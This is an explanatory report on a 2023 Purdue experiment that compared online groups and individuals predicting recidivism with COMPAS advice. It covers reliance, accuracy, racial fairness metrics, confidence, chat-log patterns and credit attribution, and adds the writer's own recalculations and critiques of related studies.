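# Groups and individuals in AI-assisted decision making: the research of Ming Yin and colleagues

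## What did the 2023 experiment ask, and how was it run?

In AI-assisted decision making, an AI makes a recommendation and people make the final decision. For example, a judge might read a computer's risk score before deciding on bail. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) asked whether small groups use such advice differently from people working alone. With an algorithm's help, both groups and individuals predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend. The groups followed the algorithm more often than the individuals did, whether it was right or wrong. They were not reliably more accurate, though their accuracy differed less between Black and White defendants.

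The four authors, Chun-Wei Chiang, Zhuoran Lu, Zhuoyan Li and Ming Yin, worked at Purdue University in Indiana. Chiang is the first author, and Yin, an associate professor of computer science, is the senior author. Purdue's staff page, *Ming Yin*, describes her work as ranging from human-computer interaction to crowdsourcing.

Most earlier experiments on AI advice had tested one person at a time, but groups make many consequential decisions. Juries decide guilt, and committees decide college admissions. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with an algorithm in child protection, also lists parole boards and hiring committees, and still calls the literature on AI support for groups "emerging". Findings about lone users might not apply to groups, because members react to each other as well as to the AI. Research on groups without AI didn't make clear what to expect either, since some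 studies found that groups beat even their best member, while others found that working together made performance worse.

Yin had already worked on that older question in *Task complexity moderates group synergy* (2021), written with Almaatouq, Alsobay, Duncan Watts and colleagues. It found that groups were more efficient than the most efficient individual on complex tasks but not on simple ones. The task was assigning students to dorm rooms under constraints, and efficiency meant the quality of the solution relative to the time taken (MIT Sloan, *When two heads aren’t better than one*). It is hard to extrapolate from this to predicting crime, because a team can divide a rooming problem among its members, but a yes-or-no guess about one defendant offers little to divide. In *The Task Space*, a later experiment with 1,231 people and 20 tasks, groups beat the best solo worker by as much as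 60% on some tasks, but on others they did up to three times worse.

### The defendants and the algorithm

Each case showed the profile of a real defendant from Broward County, Florida. The profile gave the defendant's gender, age, and race; the number of earlier adult crimes, juvenile misdemeanors, and juvenile felonies; and the current charge and whether it was a felony or a misdemeanor. The screen also showed an AI's prediction of whether the defendant would reoffend within two years. Participants then made their own yes-or-no prediction.

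The team could check the answers because the defendants' cases dated from 2013 and 2014 and their later records were public. ProPublica had obtained the county's risk scores through a public records request and matched them to criminal records. For most of the analysis in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, it counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. The data therefore record who the police arrested again, which is not quite the same as who committed another crime.

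The AI was COMPAS, a commercial algorithm that US courts use to score a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Its input comes from 137 questions put to defendants after arrest, according to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, so it draws on far more than the eight facts the participants had. COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Chiang and colleagues converted scores of 5 or more to "will reoffend" and lower scores to "will not reoffend". Participants saw only this binary answer, so they could not tell a 5 from a 10.

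The team chose this task partly because individuals and groups both make decisions in criminal justice, and because courts in several states had used COMPAS. The algorithm also has a documented racial skew, so the experiment could test whether groups and individuals respond differently to unfair advice.

COMPAS tends to make different mistakes for Black and White defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, ProPublica found that the algorithm had wrongly marked 45% of Black defendants and 23% of White defendants as future reoffenders, a mistake called a false positive. It made the opposite mistake more often for White defendants, rating 48% of White reoffenders as low risk, compared with 28% of Black reoffenders. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later identified an error in how ProPublica had assembled its data. The error inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to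 45.1% but had little effect on the false positive rates.

For the main part of the experiment, Chiang and colleagues prepared a pool of 30 profiles. In this pool, the false positive rate was 44.4% for Black defendants (four of the nine who did not reoffend) and 11.1% for White defendants (one of nine), a wider gap than in the county's data. Because these groups were so small, one different profile would have moved either rate by 11 percentage points.

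COMPAS was right about 17 of the 30 defendants in the pool (56.7%). Its predictions for these cases were rather lenient. Only five of its 13 errors were false positives, so it missed eight of the pool's 12 reoffenders and predicted "will not reoffend" for 21 of the 30 defendants.

### From recruitment to exit survey

The team preregistered the experiment, meaning it put its plan on record in advance. It recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do short online jobs for small payments. A chat group needs several people online at once, so the team first built up a panel of volunteers and ran the experiment a few days later.

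In the recruiting phase, US workers filled in a demographic survey and judged nine cases alone, with no AI and no feedback. One of the nine was an attention check that told them which answer to select. The other eight had nearly identical profiles except for race and charge degree, so the team could measure how far each person's predictions shifted with those two facts. Workers were paid $0.30 for this phase. The attention check was passed by 1,444 workers, and 326 of them came back.

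The second phase began with nine practice cases, again including one attention check. Participants saw the defendant's profile and the COMPAS prediction, gave their own answer, and then learned what the defendant had actually done. COMPAS was right on five of the other eight cases (62.5%), close to its accuracy on the whole dataset, and it again had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants. Participants' average accuracy was 63.1%. A summary page then showed them their own results next to the algorithm's, so they began the main task having seen that the AI was about as accurate as they were.

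Six formal cases followed, without feedback. The software assigned participants at random to one of two arms:

- In the individual condition, each person decided alone with the AI's prediction on the screen.
- In the group condition, people waited in an online lobby until three of them could form a group. They picked animal avatars to stay anonymous and discussed each case in a chatroom. They could not move on until every member had selected the same answer.

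Anyone in the group condition who waited more than five minutes in the lobby moved to the individual condition. Group members got a reminder after one minute of inactivity, and the software removed them from the group after two.

Every participant or group received six cases drawn from the pool of 30. Four cases covered the combinations of race (Black or White) and outcome (reoffended or did not), one for each. The other two were twin cases, with defendant profiles identical except for race. Each set therefore had three Black and three White defendants, with the same share of reoffenders in both groups. In the fairness results, a racial gap in someone's predictions could not simply reflect a real difference in reoffending among the defendants they saw.

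Participants in the second phase earned $1.00 plus $0.40 for each correct final prediction on a formal case, up to $2.40. That is a real incentive by the platform's standards, but the stakes are far lower than in a bail hearing.

After the six cases, everyone completed an exit survey alone, including people who had decided in groups. They rated how strongly each of the eight facts influenced the AI. Then they reviewed the six cases, learned the true outcomes, and divided the credit or blame for each decision on a pie chart.

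The final data include 93 people in the individual condition and 233 people in 92 groups. Each group counts once in the measures of accuracy and reliance, regardless of size, so the main comparisons are between 92 groups and 93 individuals.

### What the team measured

Chiang and colleagues took six aspects of behavior from earlier research on AI advice. The simplest is accuracy, the share of the six formal cases in which the final prediction was correct.

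Reliance is the share of cases in which the final decision matches the AI's recommendation. The team also split it according to whether the AI was right:

$$\text{reliance}=\frac{\text{cases where the decision matches the AI}}{\text{all formal cases}}$$

$$\text{over-reliance}=\frac{\text{cases where the AI is wrong and the decision matches it}}{\text{cases where the AI is wrong}}$$

$$\text{under-reliance}=\frac{\text{cases where the AI is right and the decision differs from it}}{\text{cases where the AI is right}}$$

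Suppose COMPAS is right on four of someone's six cases. The person follows it on three of those four and on one of the two where it is wrong. Their reliance is 4/6, their over-reliance 1/2 and their under-reliance 1/4. With only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong recommendation always produces the right one, so these quantities fix the person's accuracy. If *q* is the share of cases on which the AI is right, then

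$$\text{accuracy}=q\,(1-\text{under-reliance})+(1-q)\,(1-\text{over-reliance}).$$

In the example, that comes to 4/6. Following the AI more often lowers under-reliance and raises over-reliance, and the effect on accuracy depends on the balance between the two. With six cases, one changed answer moves a person's reliance by 17 percentage points, so the comparison depends on averages over many people.

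After each formal case, participants rated their confidence in the decision from 1 to 5, with group members each rating their group's decision on their own. The team analyzed confidence separately for correct and incorrect decisions, because high confidence is desirable only when the decision is correct.

To measure understanding of the AI, the team had each participant rate how much each of the eight facts influenced COMPAS. They then correlated these ratings with the strength of each fact's actual correlation with the COMPAS predictions, ignoring its direction. A score of 1 means the person's ratings tracked the real pattern perfectly, and 0 means there was no relationship. This is a narrow measure of understanding, because someone could know that prior crimes influence the algorithm most without knowing when it is likely to be wrong.

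The team calculated how fair the decisions were by comparing participants' predictions for Black and White defendants. One of its criteria is accuracy equality, which holds when decisions are equally accurate for both groups. The team did not ask participants how fair they found the decisions or the algorithm.

The researchers used the pie charts to measure accountability. People in the individual condition split credit or blame between themselves and the AI, while group members also had a slice for their teammates. To make the two conditions comparable, the researchers divided each slice by an equal share, which was 50% in the individual condition and 33.3% in the group condition. If a group member gave the AI 40% of the credit, the AI's score would be 1.2, somewhat more than an equal share.

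### Limits of the design

Of the 93 people in the individual condition, 22 had been randomly assigned to the group condition but moved because no group formed around them. Only 49 of the 92 groups kept three members, while the other 43 shrank to two when someone dropped out or the software removed them for inactivity. Pairs and trios may reach consensus in different ways, because a pair that disagrees has no majority. Removal for inactivity may also have left the groups with more attentive members. As a check, the team compared the two conditions on the practice cases and found no significant difference in accuracy or in reliance on the AI. This suggests that the participants in the two conditions were comparable, though it can't rule out subtler differences.

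Group members also saw the AI's recommendation twice, once beside the defendant's profile, as individuals did, and again in the chatroom, where a "risk analysis bot" posted it as the first message. That repetition could explain some of the groups' extra reliance on the AI.

All participants were laypeople, anonymous to one another, who met once and only by text. Chiang and colleagues warn against generalizing the results to experts or to colleagues who know each other. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021) supports this caution. Participants in its crowdsourced experiments spent less than ten seconds on most cases, and it notes that judges' decisions depend partly on things unrelated to the chance of re-arrest.

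The most serious gap is that no groups worked without AI. A full design would have had four arms, with individuals and groups each deciding with and without the algorithm. With only the two AI-assisted arms, the experiment can show that groups and individuals differed, but not whether groups decided better or worse with the AI than they would have through discussion alone. It also can't show whether a difference such as the smaller racial gap in accuracy comes from how groups handle AI advice or from people talking a case over.

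A pilot study with separate participants included one of the missing arms, in which individuals judged the 30 profiles without seeing the AI's predictions. They were right 47.5% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss. These seem to have been hard cases. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* describes an earlier experiment by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid in which 400 online participants averaged 62% accuracy on defendants from a public COMPAS dataset, compared with 65% for COMPAS.

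The pilot also addresses a weakness in the reliance measure, which counts every match with the AI, even when the person would have given the same answer without it. Unaided individuals agreed with COMPAS on 42.3% of cases, well below the level in either condition of the main experiment. Chiang and colleagues reasonably conclude that their measure reflects more than coincidental agreement.

There is no such baseline for groups, and it could be quite different. COMPAS predicted "will not reoffend" for 21 of the 30 defendants, so a group that always gave that answer would have matched the AI on 70% of them without looking at its predictions. If discussing a case makes people more lenient, that leniency would account for some of the groups' measured reliance on the AI.

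## Did groups follow the AI more, and did it make them more accurate?

Groups followed COMPAS more often than individuals did, but there was no reliable difference in accuracy. The average group's final decision matched the algorithm's recommendation in 73% of cases, compared with 60% for the average individual, a difference of about 0.8 cases out of six.

| Measure | Individuals | Groups | p-value |
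|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance | 0.60 | 0.73 | below 0.001 |
| Under-reliance | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.009 (adjusted) |
| Over-reliance | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.010 (adjusted) |
| Accuracy | 55.3% | 57.8% | 0.452 |
| Understanding of the AI (correlation) | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.344 |

Chiang and colleagues compared the averages with Welch's t-test, which does not assume that scores vary equally within the two conditions. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if groups and individuals did not differ. For under-reliance and over-reliance, the team used a Bonferroni correction, which raises p-values because running several tests makes a false positive more likely.

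Groups rejected correct advice less often, which is good, and accepted wrong advice more often, which is bad. Both differences are statistically solid.

The experiment found no significant difference in accuracy between groups and individuals, but it could easily have missed a modest advantage for groups. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the reported test statistic, runs from groups being about 4 percentage points less accurate to about 9 points more accurate.

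The groups also did not understand the algorithm reliably better than individuals did. Both correlations are close to zero, so participants in either condition had little idea which facts in a profile went with a COMPAS prediction of reoffending. The team points out that participants had only 15 cases from which to learn this.

### Why accuracy barely moved

The accuracy formula from the previous section shows how groups could rely on the AI so much more and gain so little. COMPAS was right on 56.7% of the pool, so *q* = 0.567. With the measured rates of under-reliance and over-reliance, the formula gives

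$$\text{individuals: } 0.567\times(1-0.37)+0.433\times(1-0.53)\approx 56.1\%$$

$$\text{groups: } 0.567\times(1-0.24)+0.433\times(1-0.68)\approx 57.0\%$$

Groups gained 7.4 points by accepting more correct advice (0.567 × 0.13) and lost 6.5 points by accepting more wrong advice (0.433 × 0.15), for a net gain of less than one point. These results differ slightly from the observed accuracies because the published rates are averages over people and groups who saw different sets of six cases.

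Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, derive a general version of this result. Suppose people can't tell right advice from wrong and therefore follow both equally often. If *A* is their reliance, their expected accuracy is

$$(1-q)+(2q-1)\,A.$$

The factor 2*q* − 1 determines how much accuracy increases with each extra point of reliance. It is 0.8 for an AI that is right 90% of the time and zero for a coin toss. For COMPAS on these 30 cases it is only 0.134, so 13 more points of reliance would raise accuracy by less than two points.

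Participants did slightly better than this worst case because they had some ability to spot bad advice. Individuals followed COMPAS in 63% of the cases where it was right and 53% of those where it was wrong. Groups followed it in 76% and 68%. The gap between right and wrong advice was 10 points for individuals and 8 for groups, so there is no sign that discussion made people better at telling them apart. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses a definition of appropriate reliance based on the ability to distinguish correct from incorrect advice and act on the difference. By that definition, the groups' heavier reliance on the AI was no more appropriate than the individuals' reliance.

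Neither individuals nor groups were clearly more accurate than COMPAS. Copying its prediction every time would have given 56.7% accuracy on the pool, compared with 55.3% for individuals and 57.8% for groups.

How much the groups' habits help or hurt depends on the AI. The table below illustrates this by applying the measured rates to two hypothetical algorithms. It is not a result of the experiment.

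| The AI is right | Individuals' accuracy | Groups' accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of the time | 53.4% | 49.6% | −3.8 points |
| 56.7% of the time (COMPAS on the pool) | 56.1% | 57.0% | +0.9 points |
| 90% of the time | 61.4% | 71.6% | +10.2 points |

Groups and individuals would be equally accurate with an AI that is right about 54% of the time, and COMPAS was just above that on these cases. With a much better algorithm, the same behavior would have made groups look far more accurate than individuals. But people would probably adjust their behavior. Participants had just seen COMPAS get five of eight practice cases right, and they would presumably have followed a 90% accurate algorithm more often.

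### How much of the matching was influence?

People would sometimes have given the same answer as the AI without seeing its recommendation. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) excludes these cases from its measures by counting someone as over-relying only if they first answer correctly and then switch to the AI's wrong answer. Chiang and colleagues showed the recommendation from the start and collected no first answers, so their over-reliance figure also includes people who would have made the same mistake without the AI.

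There is a reasonable case for their approach. Schoeffer and colleagues note that in many real decisions, people don't make their own judgment before seeing the AI's advice, and that people asked for a first answer may stick to it.

The pilot study allows a rough check for individuals. With only two possible answers, its participants' accuracy (47.5%) and agreement with COMPAS (42.3%) imply that they matched the algorithm on about 41% of the cases where it was right and 44% of those where it was wrong. This calculation, which is not in the team's paper, suggests the following pattern:

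| | Matches when COMPAS is right | Matches when COMPAS is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals without the AI (pilot) | about 41% | about 44% |
| Individuals with the AI | 63% | 53% |
| Groups with the AI | 76% | 68% |

Seeing the AI's recommendation seems to have raised individuals' agreement with it by about 22 points when it was right and 9 points when it was wrong, so they were somewhat selective. Groups agreed with it more than individuals did, by 13 points when it was right and 15 points when it was wrong, so their additional agreement was not selective. The pilot used different people and included no groups, so the comparison is only approximate.

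### Could majority voting explain it?

Groups might agree with the AI more often because they pool opinions. Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996), in *Bias in Judgment*, show that when groups go with the majority, an option that most individuals favor is even more popular among groups. They compare this to a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A single flip often comes up tails, but most of 1,000 flips will almost certainly be heads. Since individuals agreed with COMPAS 60% of the time, three-person groups would agree with it more often even if nobody gave the AI any special weight.

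It is possible to estimate how much more, though Chiang and colleagues did not do so. If three people each agree with the AI with probability *p*, independently of each other, the chance that at least two of them agree is

$$p^3+3p^2(1-p).$$

For *p* = 0.60 this is 64.8%, well short of the groups' 73%.

Some recommendations are more convincing than others, so *p* should vary from case to case. This variation can raise agreement with the AI under majority voting, but not by enough. If individuals agree with the AI 60% of the time on average, majority voting produces at most 67.5% agreement. It reaches that maximum when nobody agrees with the AI on a fifth of the cases and each person has a 75% chance of agreeing on the rest.

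Groups followed the AI more often than majority voting would explain, especially when its advice was wrong. Individuals followed wrong advice 53% of the time, and a majority vote among three of them would raise that to about 54%, but groups followed it 68% of the time. For correct advice, voting would raise the rate from 63% to 69%, and groups followed it 76% of the time. Voting alone should have made groups slightly better at telling correct advice from wrong advice, because it raises a 63% rate more than a 53% rate.

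These numbers are only suggestive. The individuals' 60% is an estimate with a margin of error of about five points, and if the true figure were 65%, majority voting in groups of three would give 72%. The calculation also doesn't apply to the 43 two-person groups. If pairs settled half their disagreements in the AI's favor, they would stay at 60% and the shortfall would grow. If they settled all of them that way, they would reach 84%.

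Still, the gap is what one would expect if the AI's side sometimes won even when it was outnumbered. Kerr and colleagues also model this asymmetry, for cases in which group members share an idea of what counts as a good answer, so a lone advocate of that answer can persuade the others. They stress that the answer only has to persuade the group and may be wrong by any outside standard. In three-person groups that started from 60% agreement, a lone supporter of COMPAS would have had to win over the other two a little more than a quarter of the time to produce the observed 73%.

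### What people wrote in the chatrooms

Chiang and colleagues read the groups' chat logs to see how the AI came up in discussion. They found several patterns, though they describe the analysis as exploratory.

Many groups used the recommendation as a starting point. One group opened a case with "one prior, could go either way. machine says will." The discussion could then turn into a debate about whether the algorithm's answer made sense.

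In other groups, people formed a view from the profile and cited the AI as support. One participant who expected a defendant not to reoffend wrote, "She was squeaky clean for 42 years," then added that the machine agreed.

Participants also used the algorithm as a tiebreaker. On another occasion, the same participant wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." This pattern would most directly produce the asymmetry described above, because groups that disagreed would follow COMPAS.

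Some members reposted the AI's recommendation so nobody would overlook it, and some discussed whether to trust it. One recalled that the AI had been wrong on many practice cases. Some groups never mentioned the AI and seem to have decided from the profile alone, although the recommendation may still have shaped what each member thought before typing anything.

From these logs the team drew several possible explanations for the groups' higher reliance:

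- Starting from the AI's answer may have anchored the discussion, meaning that later judgments stayed too close to it. But individuals saw the same answer at the start, and the team acknowledges that discussion could either strengthen anchoring or weaken it by exposing people to disagreement.
- Members who kept bringing up the recommendation may have come across as defenders of the AI, so that others felt pressure to agree.
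- Groups that couldn't reach consensus may have fallen back on the AI, helped by a bandwagon effect, in which people go along with a proposal because others have.

The requirement for unanimity probably matters here. A person deciding alone can act on a weak hunch, but a group whose members have conflicting hunches must agree on an answer before moving on, and the AI's recommendation was always available as a way to settle the disagreement.

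The team's main conjecture is that groups defer to the AI when their members have weak and conflicting opinions, and overrule it when one member confidently disagrees. They illustrate this with two conversations. In one, a member thought a defendant charged with felony car theft might reoffend. Another disagreed, and a third suggested going with the machine. The first then offered to go along with the others. In the other conversation, one member began by saying the case "could go either way". A second objected that this was only the defendant's second offense and that the first was a juvenile one, and the rest of the group quickly agreed to overrule the AI.

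The conjecture fits the difficulty of the task. In the pilot, people working alone rated their confidence at 3.61 out of 5 on average, and on 80% of the cases, at least a fifth of these people disagreed with the majority answer. Groups would therefore often have started out unsure and divided.

But the chat logs don't show whether any of this caused the extra reliance. Chiang and colleagues do not report how often each pattern occurred, and their three published examples of tiebreaking come from two participants. They also had no record of what members privately believed before the chat began, so they can't distinguish a group that deferred to the AI from one in which most members already agreed with it. Researchers could test the conjecture by collecting members' private answers and confidence ratings before each discussion.

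### Confidence in overruling the AI

Groups were slightly more confident than individuals in both correct and incorrect decisions, but neither difference was statistically significant. The team then split the decisions by whether they agreed with the AI, and only one of the four resulting comparisons between groups and individuals showed a reliable difference. When people correctly overruled the AI, group members' confidence averaged 4.09 out of 5, compared with 3.81 for individuals (adjusted p = 0.047).

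Individuals were much less confident when they disagreed with COMPAS, but group members showed no similar drop. Having teammates who agree with them may make it easier for people to contradict a machine.

This is weaker evidence than the reliance results. The p-value is only just below the usual threshold of 0.05. Group members also rated the same decision after the same conversation, so their ratings are not independent, and a test that treated them as independent would overstate the certainty of the difference.

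Chiang and colleagues suggest that when groups reject the AI's advice, their confidence may be better calibrated than individuals', meaning that it more closely tracks the chance of being right. The experiment supports only half of this suggestion. Groups were more confident than individuals when they rightly overruled the AI, but they were not reliably less confident when they overruled it by mistake. The result would look much the same if discussion simply made people surer about contradicting the AI. A better test would compare groups and individuals on how much their confidence differs between right and wrong overrides, but the team reports no such test.

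The team's conjecture also offers a simpler explanation for group members' greater confidence. If groups overrule the AI mainly when somebody feels strongly, their members will be confident in those decisions. Individuals will sometimes overrule it on a hunch. Although group members were more confident when they correctly overruled COMPAS, the rates of over-reliance imply that groups did so in about 14% of all cases, compared with about 20% for individuals.

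## Were the groups' decisions fairer, and who got the credit?

Groups were fairer than individuals by one measure, because their accuracy differed less between Black and White defendants. Chiang and colleagues found no reliable difference on their six other fairness metrics. Relative to an equal share, group members gave the AI slightly more credit for correct decisions than individuals did, but groups and individuals divided the blame for mistakes in much the same way.

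### Seven ways to measure a racial gap

Each metric is a rate for Black defendants minus the same rate for White defendants, so zero means no gap. A "positive" prediction is one that the defendant will reoffend.

| Metric | Rate compared between Black and White defendants |
|---|---|
| ΔPOS | defendants predicted to reoffend ÷ all defendants |
| ΔTwin | prediction for one of the twin cases (1 for "will reoffend", 0 for "will not") |
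| ΔACC | correct predictions ÷ all predictions |
| ΔFPR | non-reoffenders predicted to reoffend ÷ all non-reoffenders |
| ΔFNR | reoffenders predicted not to reoffend ÷ all reoffenders |
| ΔREL-POS | the AI's "will reoffend" predictions that people followed ÷ all such predictions |
| ΔREL-NEG | the AI's "will not reoffend" predictions that people followed ÷ all such predictions |

The team chose ΔPOS, ΔTwin and ΔACC as its primary fairness metrics because each matches a standard definition of fairness. ΔPOS is zero under demographic parity, ΔTwin is zero when people treat otherwise identical defendants alike, and ΔACC is zero under accuracy equality. The last two metrics in the table measure how people used the AI rather than what they decided.

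Decisions can easily pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose there are three Black defendants and three White defendants, and one in each group will reoffend. Someone flags the Black defendant who will reoffend and one who won't, but flags none of the White defendants. They are right about two of the three defendants in each group, which satisfies accuracy equality, even though they flagged two Black defendants and no White ones.

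When both races have the same reoffending rate *r*, as they did in every set of six cases, the metrics are linked as follows:

$$\Delta\text{POS}=(1-r)\,\Delta\text{FPR}-r\,\Delta\text{FNR}$$

$$\Delta\text{ACC}=-(1-r)\,\Delta\text{FPR}-r\,\Delta\text{FNR}$$

If people make more false positives but fewer false negatives for Black defendants, the two differences partly cancel in ΔACC and add up in ΔPOS. Accuracy equality can therefore hide racial differences in the types of mistakes people make. Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017) note in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* that researchers seldom use accuracy equality because it doesn't distinguish accuracy on people who reoffend from accuracy on people who don't.

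Equal reoffending rates also remove a well-known complication. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that false positive and false negative rates are tied to the reoffending rate and to the share of flagged people who go on to reoffend (PPV):

$$\text{FPR}=\frac{r}{1-r}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

If *r* differs between races but PPV is the same, the two error rates can't both be equal across races. In the Broward County data, *r* was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants. Because COMPAS's PPV was roughly equal for the two groups, some imbalance in its errors was unavoidable. Participants in the 2023 experiment did not face that constraint.

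### The accuracy gap shrank

| Metric | Individuals | Groups | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ΔPOS | 0.089 | 0.083 | 0.903 |
| ΔTwin | 0.011 | 0.000 | 0.890 |
| ΔACC | −0.140 | −0.018 | 0.028 |
| ΔFPR | 0.188 | 0.120 | 0.658 (adjusted) |
| ΔFNR | 0.075 | −0.065 | 0.270 (adjusted) |
| ΔREL-POS | −0.103 | −0.053 | 1.000 (adjusted) |
| ΔREL-NEG | −0.097 | −0.016 | 0.395 (adjusted) |

The p-values compare groups with individuals. They don't test whether either condition treated Black and White defendants equally.

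Individuals were right on 48.4% of Black defendants and about 62.4% of White defendants, while groups were right on 56.9% and 58.7%. The gap in accuracy therefore narrowed from about 14 points to 1.8. About 70% of the narrowing came from better accuracy on Black defendants (up 8.5 points). The rest came from worse accuracy on White defendants (down 3.7 points), which is a doubtful gain in fairness.

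The groups look almost perfectly fair by accuracy equality, but they were still more likely to wrongly flag Black defendants who would not reoffend than similar White defendants, by 12 points. Individuals made both false positives and false negatives more often for Black defendants, and both widened the accuracy gap. Groups made fewer false negatives for Black defendants, which partly offset their extra false positives. COMPAS has the same skew. The changes in the two error rates were not statistically significant on their own, so this explanation is tentative.

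### How strong is the evidence?

Chiang and colleagues tested three primary metrics without correcting for the number of tests. They applied Bonferroni corrections only to metrics calculated on subsets of the cases, such as false positives. A Bonferroni correction for the three primary metrics would raise the p-value for the accuracy gap from 0.028 to about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

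A reliable difference on any of the three metrics would have supported the claim that groups can be fairer, and three independent tests have a 14% chance of at least one false positive at the 0.05 level. This is a reason to correct for multiple comparisons, though the uncorrected figure would be appropriate if the team cared specifically about accuracy equality.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction in the accuracy gap, calculated from the p-value, is about 1 to 23 percentage points.

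The null results also don't rule out a meaningful difference in either direction. By the same calculation, the groups' racial gap in positive predictions could be about 10 points larger or smaller than the individuals' gap. For twin cases, the margin is about 16 points. Each person or group judged only one pair of twins, so the individuals' average of 0.011 amounts to a net difference of one person out of 93.

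### Did groups use a biased algorithm selectively?

Chiang and colleagues interpret the fairness results as a sign that groups used COMPAS selectively. Groups followed the biased algorithm more often than individuals did, yet their decisions were no less fair or accurate. The team also cites earlier psychological research in which group discussion reduced bias.

The reliance metrics offer little support for this reading. Individuals followed COMPAS about 10 points less often for Black defendants than for White defendants, whether or not it predicted reoffending. For groups, the difference was 5 points when COMPAS predicted reoffending and 2 points when it didn't. If anything, groups followed COMPAS more evenly across races, though neither reduction in the difference was reliable.

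People could have narrowed the accuracy gap between Black and White defendants just by following COMPAS more often, without judging when to trust it. COMPAS made four false positives for Black defendants in the pool and one for White defendants. If the eight reoffenders it missed were split by race roughly as in the county data, with three Black and five White, it was right about 53% of the Black defendants and 60% of the White defendants. That gap is about half the size of the individuals' gap.

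### Gaps that cancel out

A small average gap doesn't mean each group was fair. If half the groups were much less accurate on Black defendants and the other half on White defendants, the average gap could be zero.

In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this problem by ignoring the direction of each person's gap. Their 48 participants worked alone on simulated parole decisions under three conditions: without AI, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. The researchers generated the charts at random and balanced the recommendations so that half were right.

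The average accuracy gap between Black and White parole candidates was 26.6 points without AI, 16.7 with recommendations and 11.1 with the charts. The differences remained significant after a correction for 12 tests. Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made decisions fairer than unaided human judgment.

But their measure has a serious flaw. Even an unbiased person will usually be more accurate on one race than the other by luck when judging a handful of Black and White candidates. The measure ignores which race that is, so these differences don't cancel out in the average. They shrink as the number of cases grows, and participants judged 8 candidates without AI, 16 with recommendations and 32 with the charts. At 60% accuracy, about what participants achieved throughout, luck alone would produce average gaps of roughly 27, 19 and 14 percentage points.

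The apparent improvement may therefore come mostly from the longer conditions. The accuracy gap between men and women fell almost identically, from 24.5 to 17.2 to 11.0 points, although the charts dealt only with ethnicity. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation before the study and judged the extra variability unimportant, but the rough calculation above, which is not in their paper, suggests it matters a lot.

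The 2023 experiment avoids this problem because everyone judged six cases and the analysis kept the sign of each gap. If the signs had been ignored, luck alone would have produced an average gap of about 31 points at the groups' level of accuracy, because there were only three defendants of each race.

### Groups with different thinking styles

Chiang and colleagues also explored whether a group's mix of members mattered. They gave each participant two scores, based on the eight nearly identical profiles the participant had judged alone in the recruiting phase. The race score is the share of Black defendants the participant expected to reoffend minus the share of White defendants. The charge score is the share for defendants charged with felonies minus the share for those charged with misdemeanors.

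Together the scores form a vector, **s**, which the team called the person's cognitive style. The similarity between two people is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

$$\text{sim}(i,j)=\frac{\mathbf{s}_i\cdot\mathbf{s}_j}{\lVert\mathbf{s}_i\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{s}_j\rVert}$$

The similarity measure ranges from −1 for opposite styles to 1 for styles that point the same way. For example, if one person predicts reoffending for three of the four Black defendants and one of the four White defendants, and another does the reverse, their race scores are 0.5 and −0.5. If the charge made no difference to either of them, their similarity is −1. The measure ignores how strong a tendency is, so a slight racial lean and an extreme one in the same direction count as identical.

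The team classified a group as diverse if even its two most similar members had a negative similarity. Only 13 groups met this definition, and the other 79 were more uniform. Diverse groups followed the AI in 60% of cases, compared with 75% for uniform groups (p = 0.033), but they were not reliably more accurate.

Diverse and uniform groups also differed on the twin cases (p = 0.042). Diverse groups had an average ΔTwin of −0.231, meaning they more often expected the White twin to reoffend, while uniform groups averaged 0.038. These averages correspond to a net three of the 13 diverse groups in one direction and a net three of the 79 uniform groups in the other, so the average across all groups is 0.000.

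The results are mixed. Diverse groups were more lenient toward the Black twin, but they were also more likely to follow a "will reoffend" prediction when the defendant was Black. Uniform groups were more likely to follow it when the defendant was White (adjusted p = 0.048). These were also the few significant differences among many comparisons.

Group size may explain part of the difference in reliance. A pair counts as diverse if its one similarity score is negative, but a trio counts only if all three of its scores are. If people's vectors pointed in random directions, half of all pairs would qualify, but only one in 16 trios would. Real scores aren't random, but pairs were probably overrepresented among the 13 diverse groups. Pairs have no majority to settle a disagreement, so they might use the AI differently whatever their members' styles.

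Chiang and colleagues warn against over-interpreting the analysis because it was exploratory and included few diverse groups. They suggest that diverse groups could be formed deliberately and their decisions combined with the AI's, so that opposite biases offset each other. Acting on this suggestion would require much better evidence than a net difference of three groups.

### Dividing credit and blame

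On the exit survey's pie charts, a score of 1 means an equal share of the credit or blame. The scores adjust for the number of slices but not for group size, because teammates were given a single slice whether there were one or two of them.

For correct decisions, group members gave themselves less credit than individuals did and gave the AI more, relative to an equal share:

| Credit for correct decisions | Individuals | Groups | Adjusted p-value |
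|---|---|---|---|
| To themselves | 1.10 | 1.01 | below 0.001 |
| To the AI | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.002 |

The differences came mainly from cases where the AI was right and people followed it. When the final decision was wrong, groups and individuals did not reliably differ in how much they blamed themselves or the AI.

The claim that group members gave the AI more credit depends on the adjustment. In the original pie charts, group members gave the AI less credit than individuals did, about 32% compared with about 45%. Group members gave the AI a share closer to their own, but they also gave their teammates about a third, so the total share for humans was larger.

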